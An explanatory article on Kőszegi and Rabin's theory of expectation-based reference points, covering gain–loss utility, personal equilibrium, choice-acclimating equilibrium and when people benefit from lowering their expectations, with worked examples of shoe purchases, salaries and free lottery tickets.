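# Expectation-based reference points and the incentive to manage one's own expectations

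## How expectations become the standard for gains and losses

In economics, a reference point is the level against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 is likely to experience the pay as a $10,000 loss, even if she earned less last year. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose a formal theory in which people measure outcomes against what they rationally expected to get rather than what they already have.

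If the employee had expected $40,000, the same $50,000 would have been good news. An agent with these preferences therefore seems to have a reason to keep its expectations low. Whether it can, and whether trying would make it better off, depends on where expectations come from, which economists have explained in quite different ways.

### The utility function

Most economic models attach a value to what a person ends up with and to nothing else. Kőszegi and Rabin keep that value, which they call consumption utility, and add gain–loss utility, which comes from comparing the outcome with the reference point:

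u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is the outcome, r is the reference point and m(c) is the consumption utility of c. The function μ (mu) turns the difference in consumption utility between outcome and reference point into a sensation of gain or loss. Since μ works on consumption utility and not on physical objects, losing a paper clip hurts less than losing a $10 bill. In the simplest version, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, find in most applications of the theory, μ consists of two straight lines:

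- for a gain (x above zero), μ(x) = ηx
- for a loss (x below zero), μ(x) = ηλx

η (eta) is the weight the person gives to gain–loss utility relative to consumption utility. λ (lambda), the coefficient of loss aversion, is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain, and Kőszegi and Rabin take it to be greater than 1. Their general version of μ also allows the hundredth dollar of a loss to hurt less than the first, which the straight-line version does not. When an outcome has several dimensions, the person compares each one separately. Someone who buys shoes on impulse gains shoes and loses money, and the loss counts for more per unit of consumption utility.

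Suppose that η = 1 and λ = 3, and that the employee's consumption utility is simply her salary in thousands of dollars.

| Expected salary | Actual salary | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $50,000 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | 50 | +10 | 60 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

These parameter values imply less loss aversion overall than the 3 suggests. Below the reference point, an extra dollar is worth 4, made up of 1 in consumption utility and 3 in avoided loss. Above it, an extra dollar is worth 2, made up of 1 in consumption utility and 1 in added gain. The ratio is two to one, in line with what Kőszegi and Rabin treat as the conventional estimate of loss aversion in their 2007 companion paper, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*.

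People often expect a range of outcomes, so the reference point can itself be a lottery. The person then compares what she gets with every outcome she thought possible, and weights each comparison by its probability. Suppose she expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50, and losses count three times as much as gains. Compared with $0, she has gained $50, which adds ½ × 1 × 50 = 25 to her gain–loss utility. Compared with $100, she has lost $50, which subtracts ½ × 3 × 50 = 75. Her gain–loss utility is therefore −50, and adding the consumption utility of 50 gives a total of zero. She feels no better than someone who expected nothing and got nothing, although she received the average of what she expected.

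When the outcome is uncertain as well, the calculation averages twice, once over the outcomes and once over the reference lottery. If F is the lottery the person faces and G the lottery she expected, Kőszegi and Rabin write her utility as

U(F | G) = ∬ u(c | r) dG(r) dF(c)

A person who expected the gamble between $0 and $100, and then faces it, has an average consumption utility of 50. A quarter of the time she gets $100 and compares it with $0, which adds 25, and another quarter of the time she gets $0 and compares it with $100, which subtracts 75. Her total is again zero, so the risk lowers her utility by 50 even though her expectations were accurate.

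### Why a lower reference point raises utility

Kőszegi and Rabin's first formal result is that, for a fixed outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier. One lottery is lower than another if its chance of reaching any given outcome level is never higher, and is smaller for at least one level. The result holds because raising r lowers the difference m(c) − m(r), and μ always falls when that difference falls. With the same parameters as before, receiving $50 is worth −100 to someone who was sure of getting $100, zero to someone who expected the even gamble, and 100 to someone who was sure of getting nothing.

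Loss aversion strengthens this incentive but does not create it. O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out that with λ = 1 the formula reduces to (1 + η)m(c) − ηm(r), and that the model then coincides with the standard one. This is correct for choices, because the last term is constant for a given reference point and cannot affect which option is best. But the models still differ on how well off the person is. The term −ηm(r) falls as r rises, so she would still prefer to have expected less. The incentive disappears only when η = 0.

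How far a person benefits from lowering her reference point depends on how the model values gains. In *Loss Aversion Equilibrium*, a paper on strategic games, Shalev (1997) gave gains no extra value. A player whose payoff reaches the reference point gets only that payoff, and one who falls short also suffers a penalty proportional to the shortfall. Lowering the reference point therefore helps only until it equals the outcome. In Kőszegi and Rabin's function, lowering it further still helps, but at the slower rate η, down to the worst outcome the person can bring herself to expect.

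The result holds the outcome fixed, and expecting less raises the total only if the outcome does not fall too. In the last row of the table, an employee who expects $40,000 and gets it has a total of 40, which is less than she would have had from expecting $50,000 and getting that.

Earlier theorists had noticed the temptation to lower one's own expectations. David Bell, who published a theory of disappointment in 1985, used the example of a $5,000 bonus, which delights a worker who expected no bonus and disappoints one who expected $10,000. In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1988), Bell remarked that people who are particularly averse to disappointment may learn to be pessimistic. Gollier and Muermann, in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment* (2006), regard this as a gap in the theory, because Bell took expectations as given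 and nothing in the theory stops a person from wanting the most pessimistic expectation possible. A theory in which expectations affect utility needs to explain what constrains them.

### From the status quo to expectations

Early work took the status quo as the reference point. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz suggested that people value gains and losses relative to their present wealth, and in 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this idea central to prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Kahneman and Tversky mostly used current assets as the reference point, but they acknowledged that people sometimes judge gains and losses against "an expectation or aspiration level" (quoted in O'Donoghue and Sprenger).

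Disappointment theories measure gains and losses against what a person expected. Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, assumed that utility falls when the result is worse than the person's prior expectation and rises when it is better. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, derived a similar pattern from axioms, using one more parameter than standard expected-utility theory. His reference point is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds as good as the lottery. Shalev applied the idea to games, requiring each player's equilibrium reference point to equal the value she gets from play. These theories all reduce the expected lottery to one number. Kőszegi and Rabin keep the whole distribution, so a person in their model can receive a gamble's average payoff and still feel a loss.

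Kőszegi and Rabin argued that the experiments cited in favour of the status quo as the reference point could not distinguish it from expectations, because subjects in virtually all of them had good reason to expect to keep what they had. Outside the laboratory, the status quo and expectations often differ. A merchant who sells stock as planned does not feel its sale as a loss, but does feel a failed sale as a loss of money. A patient who has braced herself for a painful dental procedure and then learns that she does not need it may feel this as a gain, even though what she owns has not changed. Kőszegi and Rabin call it an extreme assumption that expectations completely determine the reference point. They adopted it when little direct evidence existed, mainly because it reconciled existing interpretations and fitted intuition in many examples.

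Economists still propose other rules for setting the reference point. *A Theory of Disappointment* (Chauveau and Nalpas) uses the expected utility of the lottery. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) uses whichever outcome maximizes a utility function with a penalty for losses, so the reference point does not depend on expectations.

### Beliefs from a little while ago

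In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is the belief a person held in the recent past, between the time she first focused on the decision and shortly before the outcome, rather than her belief when the outcome arrives. In their example, someone who has long expected $100 learns five minutes ahead of time that she will certainly not receive it. Her belief changes at once, but her reference point is still the old expectation, so five minutes later she experiences the missing money as a loss. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the loss is worth −300, the same as without the warning.

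Because the reference point lags behind expectations, the easiest way to manage them, becoming pessimistic at the last minute, comes too late to make a bad outcome feel less like a loss. Pessimism adopted earlier might work, but the theory doesn't specify how much earlier, and Kőszegi and Rabin concede that choosing the right notion of recent expectations takes judgment. A shopper who has thought about a pair of shoes for weeks compares the price with the prices she had imagined, while one who never considered buying shoes until she saw them in the store has only the price in front of her. When a long time passes between a decision and its result, as with an extended warranty on an appliance, the reference point has time to adjust to the decision.

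### Forecast, reference point and aspiration level

In ordinary speech, "expectation" can mean either a forecast or a reference point, and in the case of the missing $100 the two differ. A forecast is an agent's estimate of the outcome it will get, and it can be scored for accuracy. After the bad news, the woman correctly forecasts $0. Her reference point, the standard she compares that outcome with, is still $100. It can't be right or wrong because it isn't a prediction. A third concept, the aspiration level, is the outcome an agent treats as good enough.

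Studies of taxi drivers, beginning with work by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 1997, suggest that some drivers work toward a daily income target and are more likely to quit early after a good morning. Kőszegi and Rabin explain the target as expected income, so a driver who generally makes $200 a day has a target close to $200. Their model has no level at which she is satisfied, despite what the word "target" suggests. With η = 1 and λ = 3, an extra dollar is worth 4 to her while she is below her expected income and 2 once she is above it. She still values more money at that point, but may stop driving because it is no longer worth the effort.

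Suppose this driver expected to take in $200, needs $120 to cover the rent on her cab, and hears at noon that the airport has closed. Her forecast may now be $150, while her reference point is still $200 and her aspiration level is $120. If she lowers her forecast without good reason, she will plan her afternoon badly. A lower reference point would make the same takings feel better, and a lower aspiration level would send her home sooner. The three numbers need not change together. Setting one equal to another, such as the aspiration level to the forecast, is a further assumption about the agent. Under that assumption, any motive for lowering one of the two is also a motive for lowering the other.

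### Ways of managing expectations

An agent that wants its outcomes to compare well with its expectations can lower its expectations without changing the facts, as when a student convinces herself that she failed an exam she probably passed. It can also change the action that the expectation is about. For example, someone who does not enter a competition accurately expects not to win it. Or the agent can wait until its expectation is fixed and then do something better than it had planned. Kőszegi and Rabin touch on this last method when they discuss Rebecca Stone's work on spending and saving: a treat that a person gives herself tends to please her more if she did not plan it.

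Theories of what determines expectations differ on which methods of managing them can succeed. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 model, people predict their own behavior correctly, so they can expect only what they will in fact do. They cannot hold a gloomy belief that they know to be false, or plan to surprise themselves. Their expectations must come from a personal equilibrium, which is a plan they will want to carry out if they expect to carry it out. In their 2007 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin added the case of a commitment made long before its outcome, where the choice itself becomes the reference point. People can then lower their expectations, but only by choosing an option that offers less. Shalev had made a related distinction ten years earlier, between players who keep their reference point fixed while they consider a different move and players who let it shift with the move.

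In Gollier and Muermann's model, the agent makes a decision and then directly chooses its belief about the result, which need not match the true odds. A pessimistic belief protects the agent from later disappointment but takes away the enjoyment of looking forward to good outcomes, so the agent settles on a compromise. If it placed no weight on that enjoyment, its best belief would be that the worst possible outcome is certain.

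## Personal equilibrium as a limit on what one can expect

Suppose an employee will get a salary of $50,000 if she asks for it and $40,000 if she stays silent. With η = 1 and λ = 3, she would be happiest expecting $40,000 and then receiving $50,000. But if she did expect $40,000, she would prefer to ask, since asking would give her a utility of 60 and staying silent would give her 40. If she knows this about herself, she cannot expect $40,000.

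Kőszegi and Rabin build this restriction into their 2006 theory by requiring every plan to be a personal equilibrium, meaning one that the agent will want to carry out once she expects to. Some papers call this an "unacclimating personal equilibrium" because the reference point does not adapt when the agent considers departing from the plan. Kőszegi and Rabin offer fully rational expectations as a first approximation and note that their utility function would work with any other account of how people form beliefs.

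### The formal definition

People often form expectations before they know which options they will have. A shopper may not know the price, and a driver may not know the afternoon's wage. The definition therefore starts with a probability distribution Q over the choice sets the agent might face, D₁, D₂ and so on. Each choice set contains lotteries over outcomes, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. A plan picks one option, Fᵢ, from each choice set Dᵢ. Together with Q, the plan implies an overall lottery

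G = ∫ Fᵢ dQ(i)

If there are only a few possible choice sets, G is simply the average of the planned options, weighted by how likely each choice set is. The plan is a personal equilibrium if, for every choice set Dᵢ and every alternative F′ in it,

U(Fᵢ | G) ≥ U(F′ | G)

As before, U(F | G) is the utility of facing the lottery F after expecting the lottery G. G is the reference point because it describes what the agent expected before she learned which choice set she would get. The inequality must hold for each choice set separately. If she would abandon the plan at one price, she cannot expect to follow it at that price, and her overall expectation must reflect this.

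G also appears on both sides of the inequality. When the agent considers switching to F′, she compares it with what she has been expecting. Switching would not change that expectation, because she formed it before acting. If it did, she would be choosing her reference point together with her action, as she does when she commits early.

### Shoes at a known price

Kőszegi and Rabin's main example is a shopper who gets a consumption utility of 1 from a pair of shoes, the same as from a dollar. Suppose she knows the price, p, in advance. Shoes and money are separate dimensions, and again η = 1 and λ = 3.

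If she expected to buy, buying gives her 1 − p, with no gain or loss. Not buying gives her a loss of 3 for the missing shoes and a gain of p for the money she keeps, for a total of p − 3. Buying is at least as good whenever the price is $2 or less.

If she expected not to buy, not buying gives her zero utility. Buying gives her 1 − p in consumption utility, a gain of 1 for the shoes and a loss of 3p for the money, for a total of 2 − 4p. Not buying is therefore at least as good whenever the price is $0.50 or more.

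Below $0.50, then, buying is the only personal equilibrium. A shopper who would like to protect herself by expecting to go without shoes cannot do so, because she knows she would buy them anyway. Above $2, not buying is the only equilibrium. In between, each expectation fulfils itself. At a price of $1.20, for example:

| She expected to | What she does | Consumption utility | Gain or loss in shoes | Gain or loss in money | Total |
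|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buys | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Buy | Does not buy | 0 | −3 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| Not buy | Does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not buy | Buys | −0.2 | +1 | −3.6 | −2.8 |

A shopper who expected to buy loses 1.6 by changing her mind, and one who expected not to buy loses 2.8. The two have identical tastes and face the same price, yet each strictly prefers to do what she expected to do.

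In a third equilibrium, the shopper expects to buy with a probability that leaves her indifferent. At $1.20 that probability is 7/11, or about 64%. Kőszegi and Rabin regard this equilibrium as unstable. If she thought she was even slightly more likely to buy, she would strictly prefer to buy.

Uncertainty about the price can remove some of this freedom. At a known price of $0.70, the shopper could expect to buy or not to buy, and either expectation would come true. If the shoes will instead be free or cost $3, with equal probability, she will take them if they are free and refuse them at $3, so she can only expect an even chance of getting shoes without paying. If the price then turns out to be $0.70, which she had thought too unlikely to affect her expectations, buying gives her −1.3 and not buying gives her −1.5, so she buys. In general, if q is the chance of free shoes, the most she will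 pay at an unexpected intermediate price is (1 + q)/2 dollars. Kőszegi and Rabin call this an attachment effect. She cannot avoid it by expecting less, because she knows she would take free shoes. The attachment can leave her worse off than if she had been unable to buy shoes at all.

### The best plan she will carry out

When several expectations would be self-fulfilling, the agent can still rank them. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that a person can make any plan she will follow through on, and so will choose her favourite. The preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest U(G | G), the expected utility of facing lottery G when she expects G.

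At $1.20, a shopper who expects to buy the shoes and does so gets a utility of −0.2, while one who expects not to buy and doesn't gets zero. In the unstable equilibrium, she is unsure whether she will buy, and her utility is about −1.15 because she faces a loss of either shoes or money. Her preferred personal equilibrium is therefore not to buy. At $0.80 it is to buy, which gives her 0.2. The preferred equilibrium switches at $1, which is what the shoes are worth to her apart from gains and losses.

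Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when an agent chooses among certain outcomes and the gain–loss function consists of two straight lines, the preferred personal equilibrium is always the outcome with the highest consumption utility. If the agent expects that outcome, c, switching to another cannot raise her consumption utility. Whatever she gains in some dimensions, she loses at least as much in others, and she feels the losses more strongly, so c is a personal equilibrium. It is also the best one, because expecting and receiving a certain outcome produces no gain or loss. Its total utility is therefore just its consumption utility, and no other outcome has more. Randomizing does not help either, because when an agent faces the same lottery that she expected, every possible gain has a matching loss of the same size and probability, and the loss counts for more.

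When outcomes are certain, an agent who can select her favourite equilibrium makes the same choice, and ends up just as well off, as she would if gains and losses did not matter to her. Lowering her reference point does not help, because in equilibrium the outcome falls with it and gain–loss utility stays at zero. She therefore does best by expecting the best outcome she can have.

Both halves of this conclusion depend on their assumptions. If the shopper cannot select her favourite equilibrium, she may not buy shoes at $0.80 only because she expected not to buy them. If outcomes are uncertain, even her preferred equilibrium can lead to choices that do not maximize consumption utility. For example, the shopper who expects an even chance of free shoes will pay at most $0.75 if she unexpectedly faces a price, although she values the shoes at $1.

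### Plans that cover several periods

In the 2006 model, people feel gains and losses only when the outcome arrives. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) lets people feel them earlier, when news changes their beliefs about future consumption. A weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how much such news counts relative to a gain or loss in current consumption. A person who learns in March that her summer holiday has been cancelled feels a loss in March, multiplied by γ, and has adjusted her expectations by the time summer comes.

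A plan now has to specify what she will do in every period and in every situation that might arise, and she has to be willing to follow all of it. Kőszegi and Rabin find the plans that meet this condition by working backwards:

1. In the last period, a plan is credible if the person would want to follow it, given the expectations that the plan itself creates.
2. In the period before, she evaluates each possible action by assuming that she will follow it with the best credible plan for the last period. A plan that starts in this period is credible if it continues in that way and if, given the expectations it creates, its first action is the best available.
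3. The same step applies to each earlier period, back to the first decision.
4. Before any of these decisions, she picks the credible plan with the highest expected utility. This is the preferred personal equilibrium.

Take a person who has $100 to spend over two months and earns no interest. Each extra dollar she spends in a month is worth a little less to her than the one before, so the best plan she could commit to is to spend $50 in each. In the second month she will spend whatever is left, so she can depart from the plan only in the first. Suppose she has planned an even split and surprises herself in the first month by spending an extra dollar. Measured in units of marginal consumption utility, that dollar brings her 1 from consumption plus a gain of 1 from the surprise. It also reduces her utility by 1 next month and causes an immediate loss of 3γ, because her prospects have worsened.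 She keeps to the plan if 1 + 3γ is at least 2, that is, if γ is at least one third. If γ is lower, she would break the plan, so she cannot expect an even split and has to plan on spending more in the first month, even though the even split would have been better for her.

### Choosing among credible expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin remark that letting the person choose the best credible plan amounts to assuming that she can "form any credible expectations at will", and that she changes her future preferences by doing so. This is a limited form of expectation management. At a price of $1.20, the shopper chooses the expectation of going without shoes for its effect. Once she holds it, she no longer wants to buy, and she is 0.2 better off than if she had expected to buy.

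However, she can choose only expectations that will come true, so a new expectation benefits her only if it changes what she does. Here it changes her preferences, which leads her to keep her $1.20. The employee who can have $50,000 by asking gains nothing from being able to choose her expectations, because only one is credible.

The best argument that people have even this much control over their expectations is that these expectations concern their own behaviour. Someone who decides on the way to the store not to buy shoes changes what she expects to do, but she could not change the price she expects by making a decision.

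But she may already have a different expectation. In a draft of *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) acknowledge that their earlier argument for the preferred equilibrium overlooked this. Nobody is born with correct beliefs about all their future decisions, and if news about the future affects utility, changing one's plans can hurt. They propose a more general solution, the optimal consistent plan, which starts from whatever beliefs the person has and accounts for the disutility of revising them.

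The shoe example shows how large that loss can be. Suppose the shopper has been expecting to buy at $1.20 and considers, ahead of time, switching to not buying. The switch brings bad news about shoes, worth −3γ, and good news about money, worth 1.2γ. She therefore loses 1.8γ immediately to avoid a later total of −0.2, which is worthwhile only if γ is less than one ninth. If γ, the weight she puts on news about the future, is larger than that, she will keep the inferior plan. She is rational and knows that the other plan is credible, but she already expects to buy, and changing that expectation would hurt her more than it would help her later.

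The draft gives two conditions under which the preferred personal equilibrium is the right prediction. First, the person must be able to settle on her plan without emotional pain, either because she learned of the decision so early that news about it did not yet matter to her, or because she had never really focused on it before. Second, she must not want to switch to another equilibrium later. Kőszegi and Rabin expect the second condition to cause less trouble, since a person who would not like carrying out the other plan will usually not enjoy switching to it either. They regard personal equilibrium itself as only a consistency requirement, that a person make no plan she believes she will abandon. The published version also warns that the preferred equilibrium is likely to be too strong an assumption in many circumstances.

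People also seem to hold some expectations without having chosen them. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, describes a person whose pessimism about life makes her lethargic. Exercise and study then take more effort, so she avoids them, and her life turns out as badly as she expected. If she had been optimistic, she would have had the energy for both, and her optimism would have proved correct. She may much prefer the optimistic equilibrium, but Kőszegi doubts that she can simply choose it. The case that people can control their expectations is therefore strongest for a deliberate plan made early, such as whether to buy shoes next month, and much weaker for a general outlook that took years to form.

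### Origins in anticipation and psychological games

Kőszegi developed the idea of personal equilibrium for emotions about the future in general, including hope and anxiety, and an earlier version of the 2010 paper supplied the framework for the 2006 theory. The model has two periods and treats the person in each as a separate decision-maker, or "self". The first self may make a choice and then forms an expectation about the second period. The second self acts with that expectation already in place. Both selves may care about the expectation as well as about what physically happens.

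Economists usually solve such problems by backward induction, working out what the second self will do and then how the first self will respond. That method fails here because the second self's preferences depend on the first self's expectation, which in turn depends on what the second self will do. Kőszegi therefore solves for the expectation and the behavior together. In a personal equilibrium, each self does what is best for it, and the expectation matches what the second self does given that expectation. The first self generally cannot choose among the expectations that would be accurate, and the second self acts too late to affect the expectation. Preferred personal equilibrium adds the assumption that the person can choose among the accurate expectations.

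Even without that power, a person can influence her expectations by changing her options. One of Kőszegi's examples concerns an athlete who is recovering from knee surgery. These are the utilities he assigns to three of her options, depending on what she expected to do:

| She expected to | Train hard alone | Not train | Use a motivating trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train hard alone | 16 | 15 | 14 |
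| Not train | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Use a motivating trainer | 13 | 10 | 12 |

If she can only train hard alone or not train, both expectations are self-fulfilling. Expecting to train gives her a utility of 16 and expecting not to gives her 4, and she may end up with the worse one. If she can also hire a trainer, expecting not to train is no longer self-fulfilling, because she would then prefer the trainer (5) to doing nothing (4). Expecting to use the trainer isn't self-fulfilling either, because she would then prefer to train alone (13 against 12). Leaving aside plans that randomize, the only remaining equilibrium is to train alone. She never uses the trainer, but because she has the option, she can no longer expect not to train.

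The wider idea that preferences may depend on beliefs came from game theory. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti studied players whose payoffs depend on what they believe as well as on what everyone does. Battigalli and Dufwenberg argue in *Dynamic psychological games* (2009) that traditional game theory was poorly suited to analysing emotions, reciprocity based on others' intentions, or concern for others' opinions. In *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games* (2019), Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg describe the resulting field as an extension of standard theory in which a player's utility at the end of a game can depend on the players' beliefs about one another.

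In the equilibrium that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti defined in 1989, all players hold correct beliefs and do what is best for them given those beliefs. Kőszegi describes personal equilibrium as a version of this for one player with several selves, but with an important difference in timing. In Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti's model of games that unfold over time, utility depends only on the beliefs that players hold at the start, so nothing they do can affect those beliefs. Kőszegi's first self can influence the expectation by acting before it forms.

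Battigalli and Dufwenberg later extended the 1989 framework, and Kőszegi and Rabin's 2008 draft presents its model as a special case of the extended framework, with one person and many selves. But in the extended framework a player can change later preferences only by taking a different action, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin's agent can change them just by changing her plan. They defend this difference by arguing that people can probably choose their favourite plan for their own behaviour, but not for anyone else's.

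### When a personal equilibrium exists

A theory that allows only self-fulfilling expectations would be of little use if there were often none. That can happen when the agent has to expect one definite action. Kőszegi's athlete has a fourth option, which is to train alone but do a mediocre job. With all four options available, no expectation of a single action is self-fulfilling. If she expects to train hard alone, she would rather do a mediocre job. If she expects to do a mediocre job, or not to train at all, she would rather use the trainer. If she expects to use the trainer, she would rather train hard alone.

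Kőszegi proves that at least one personal equilibrium exists if the agent can randomize, meaning that every choice set she might face in the second period also contains all mixtures of its options. In their 2006 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin apply this theorem to their model and add that a preferred personal equilibrium also exists.

Investment is harder to analyse, because an investor can trade many times and adjust to each change in prices. Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues (2023), in *Reference dependence and endogenous anchors*, solved the problem for complete markets, in which an investor can buy any pattern of payoffs that fits her budget. She has exactly one personal equilibrium if gains and losses matter little to her, and infinitely many if they matter a lot. In the latter case, she arranges her portfolio to have a substantial chance of ending up with one particular amount, or one of a few,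 because a definite target limits disappointment. Many different targets can be the best choice for an investor who already expects to reach them.

In one example, an extra bit of utility is worth about twice as much below the reference point as above it, the same ratio as for the shoe shopper. An investor with a horizon longer than about 5.2 years has a single equilibrium, and one with a shorter horizon has infinitely many. At the 5.2-year cutoff, she initially puts about 16% of her wealth in stocks, compared with about 50% if she did not care about gains and losses.

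Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues also find that the preferred equilibrium tends to be the most pessimistic, and they take this as support for keeping expectations fairly low. The investor in that equilibrium forecasts her results correctly rather than underestimating them. She expects less because she has chosen a portfolio that will give her less, in return for a smaller risk of disappointment.

Most real markets are incomplete, meaning that some patterns of payoffs cannot be bought. In *On the existence of personal equilibria*, Carassus and Rásonyi (2025) proved that personal equilibria exist in such markets too, even when the investor trades over many periods, and that at least one of them is a preferred personal equilibrium. They knew of no earlier work on the question. Their investor divides her money between a risky asset and a bank account that pays no interest, and she judges her final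 wealth against the whole distribution of final wealth she expects from her own strategy.

The proof starts from the fact that each strategy the investor might expect to follow has a single best response. A personal equilibrium is a strategy that is the best response to itself. Carassus and Rásonyi show that a small change in the expected strategy changes the best response only slightly, and that both stay within a limited set of strategies. Schauder's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one strategy is its own best response. To find a preferred equilibrium, they take a sequence of personal equilibria whose utilities approach the highest possible level and show that it has a limit that is also a personal equilibrium.

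The theorem requires price changes to be bounded, and in every period the price must have a minimum probability of rising by a minimum amount, and likewise of falling. The utility of wealth must have an upper limit. The most restrictive condition for Kőszegi and Rabin's theory is that the gain–loss function must be smooth at the reference point. Losses can still count for more than gains, but the slope cannot change abruptly at zero, as it does when the function consists of two straight lines. The proof therefore does not cover the function in the shoe example, and Carassus and Rásonyi leave that case to future research. The theorem also does not determine which expectation an investor will hold. Earlier work had shown that there can be more than one personal equilibrium, and Carassus and Rásonyi do not know whether there can also be more than one preferred personal equilibrium.

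## When the choice itself sets the expectation

The employee who can have $50,000 by asking cannot expect $40,000, because she knows she will ask. Suppose instead that she signs a contract in January for a salary she will receive in December. By December she has long expected the contracted salary, so her choice in January sets her reference point as well as her pay. She can lower her expectation by signing for less, and it will still be accurate.

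An agent choosing a guaranteed salary gains nothing by lowering her expectation, because her pay falls with it. Committing early becomes valuable when outcomes are uncertain, because she can then choose how much disappointment to risk.

### Choosing the outcome and the reference point together

In their 2007 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin call the best choice of this kind a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. An option F in the choice set D meets the definition if, for every alternative F′ in D,

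U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′)

For an agent who decides late, the right-hand side would be U(F′ | F). An agent who decides early judges each option as it will feel once she has come to expect it. She can commit to the option with the highest expected utility, so her choice is also the best one for her by her own utility function.

If consumption utility is proportional to money and the gain–loss function consists of two straight lines, her utility is

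U(F | F) = E[F] − ½η(λ − 1)S(F)

E[F] is the average outcome, and S(F) is the average distance between two independent draws from F, one for what the agent gets and one for what she expected. Because losses count for more than equal gains, the value of F is reduced by a penalty that grows with the spread of the outcomes. Two draws from an even gamble between $0 and $100 differ by $100 half the time, so S(F) is 50. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the penalty is also 50, and the gamble is worth zero, as before.

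The penalty applies only to uncertainty that remains after the reference point has formed. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a person chooses between $10,000 next month and a coin flip for $25,000 next month, with the coin flipped in front of her today. She has a month to get used to the result, so she compares the options by expected consumption utility alone.

### Turning down a free chance

Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket that wins an amount g with probability p. She must accept or refuse long before the draw, and she learns the result only when the prize is due. Refusing gives her zero for certain. If she accepts, her utility has three parts:

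- Her consumption utility is pg on average.
- With probability p she wins, and compares the prize with the chance 1 − p of getting nothing. This adds p(1 − p)ηg.
- With probability 1 − p she gets nothing, and compares that with the chance p of winning. This subtracts p(1 − p)ηλg.

The ticket is therefore worth

pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)]

For a prize of $100, with η = 1 and λ = 3, this gives:

| Chance of winning | Consumption utility | Gains | Losses | Total |
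|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | +9 | −27 | −8 |
| 25% | 25 | +18.75 | −56.25 | −12.5 |
| 50% | 50 | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | +24 | −72 | +12 |
| 90% | 90 | +9 | −27 | +72 |

She refuses a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100, because she would rather not hope to win than face a 90% chance of disappointment. A 25% chance is even worse, because the extra disappointment outweighs the extra winnings. At 50% she is indifferent, and above that she accepts.

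In general, she refuses when p is below 1 − 1/[η(λ − 1)], which is possible whenever η(λ − 1) is greater than 1. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that this condition holds for anyone who, counting consumption utility, values a dollar below the reference point at least twice as much as a dollar above it. If gain–loss utility matters enough, the agent prefers a sure amount to any gamble, even one whose outcomes are all better.

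An agent who decides late never chooses a dominated option, such as refusing the ticket, because more money is always better when the reference point is fixed. If she expected nothing, the 10% ticket would be worth 20 to her. If she expected to accept it, accepting would give her −8 and refusing would give her −30. She can therefore only expect to accept, and she ends up with −8. If she could have given up the ticket in advance, she would have had zero.

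In the disappointment theories of Bell, Loomes and Sugden, and Gul, the agent also judges an outcome against the gamble they chose, but these theories do not distinguish early decisions from late ones or from surprises. They differ on whether an agent may refuse a free ticket. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019) note in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that the theories of Loomes and Sugden and of Gul rule out dominated choices. In Gul's theory, the value of a gamble is an average of its outcomes with extra weight on the disappointing ones, so it can't fall below the worst outcome. If disappointing outcomes count double, a 10% chance of $100 is worth about 5.3. Bell measures disappointment from the gamble's average. With linear gains and losses, this gives a ticket with two outcomes exactly the value in the table,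 so Bell's agent may refuse it too.

### Is it reasonable to refuse?

Kőszegi and Rabin accept that choosing a dominated option may seem counterintuitive, but they cite some support for it. Frederick and Loewenstein suggested that a small chance of release could make a prisoner worse off, because remaining in prison would become harder to bear. In experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu, people valued some gambles at less than their worst possible outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin see a milder form of the same motive behind the high prices consumers pay to insure against modest losses.

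The experimental support is disputed. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) cites later work suggesting that the result of Gneezy, List and Wu does not replicate. Whether the agent ever refuses a free ticket also depends on how strong loss aversion is. The paper reports a meta-analysis in which the average λ, with η set to 1, is between 1.8 and 2.1, and about 38% of the estimates are above 2. With λ = 2, the agent accepts every free ticket. Many applied papers assume that η(λ − 1) is at most 1, and Meisner and von Wangenheim think this is mainly because the assumption keeps the mathematics well behaved.

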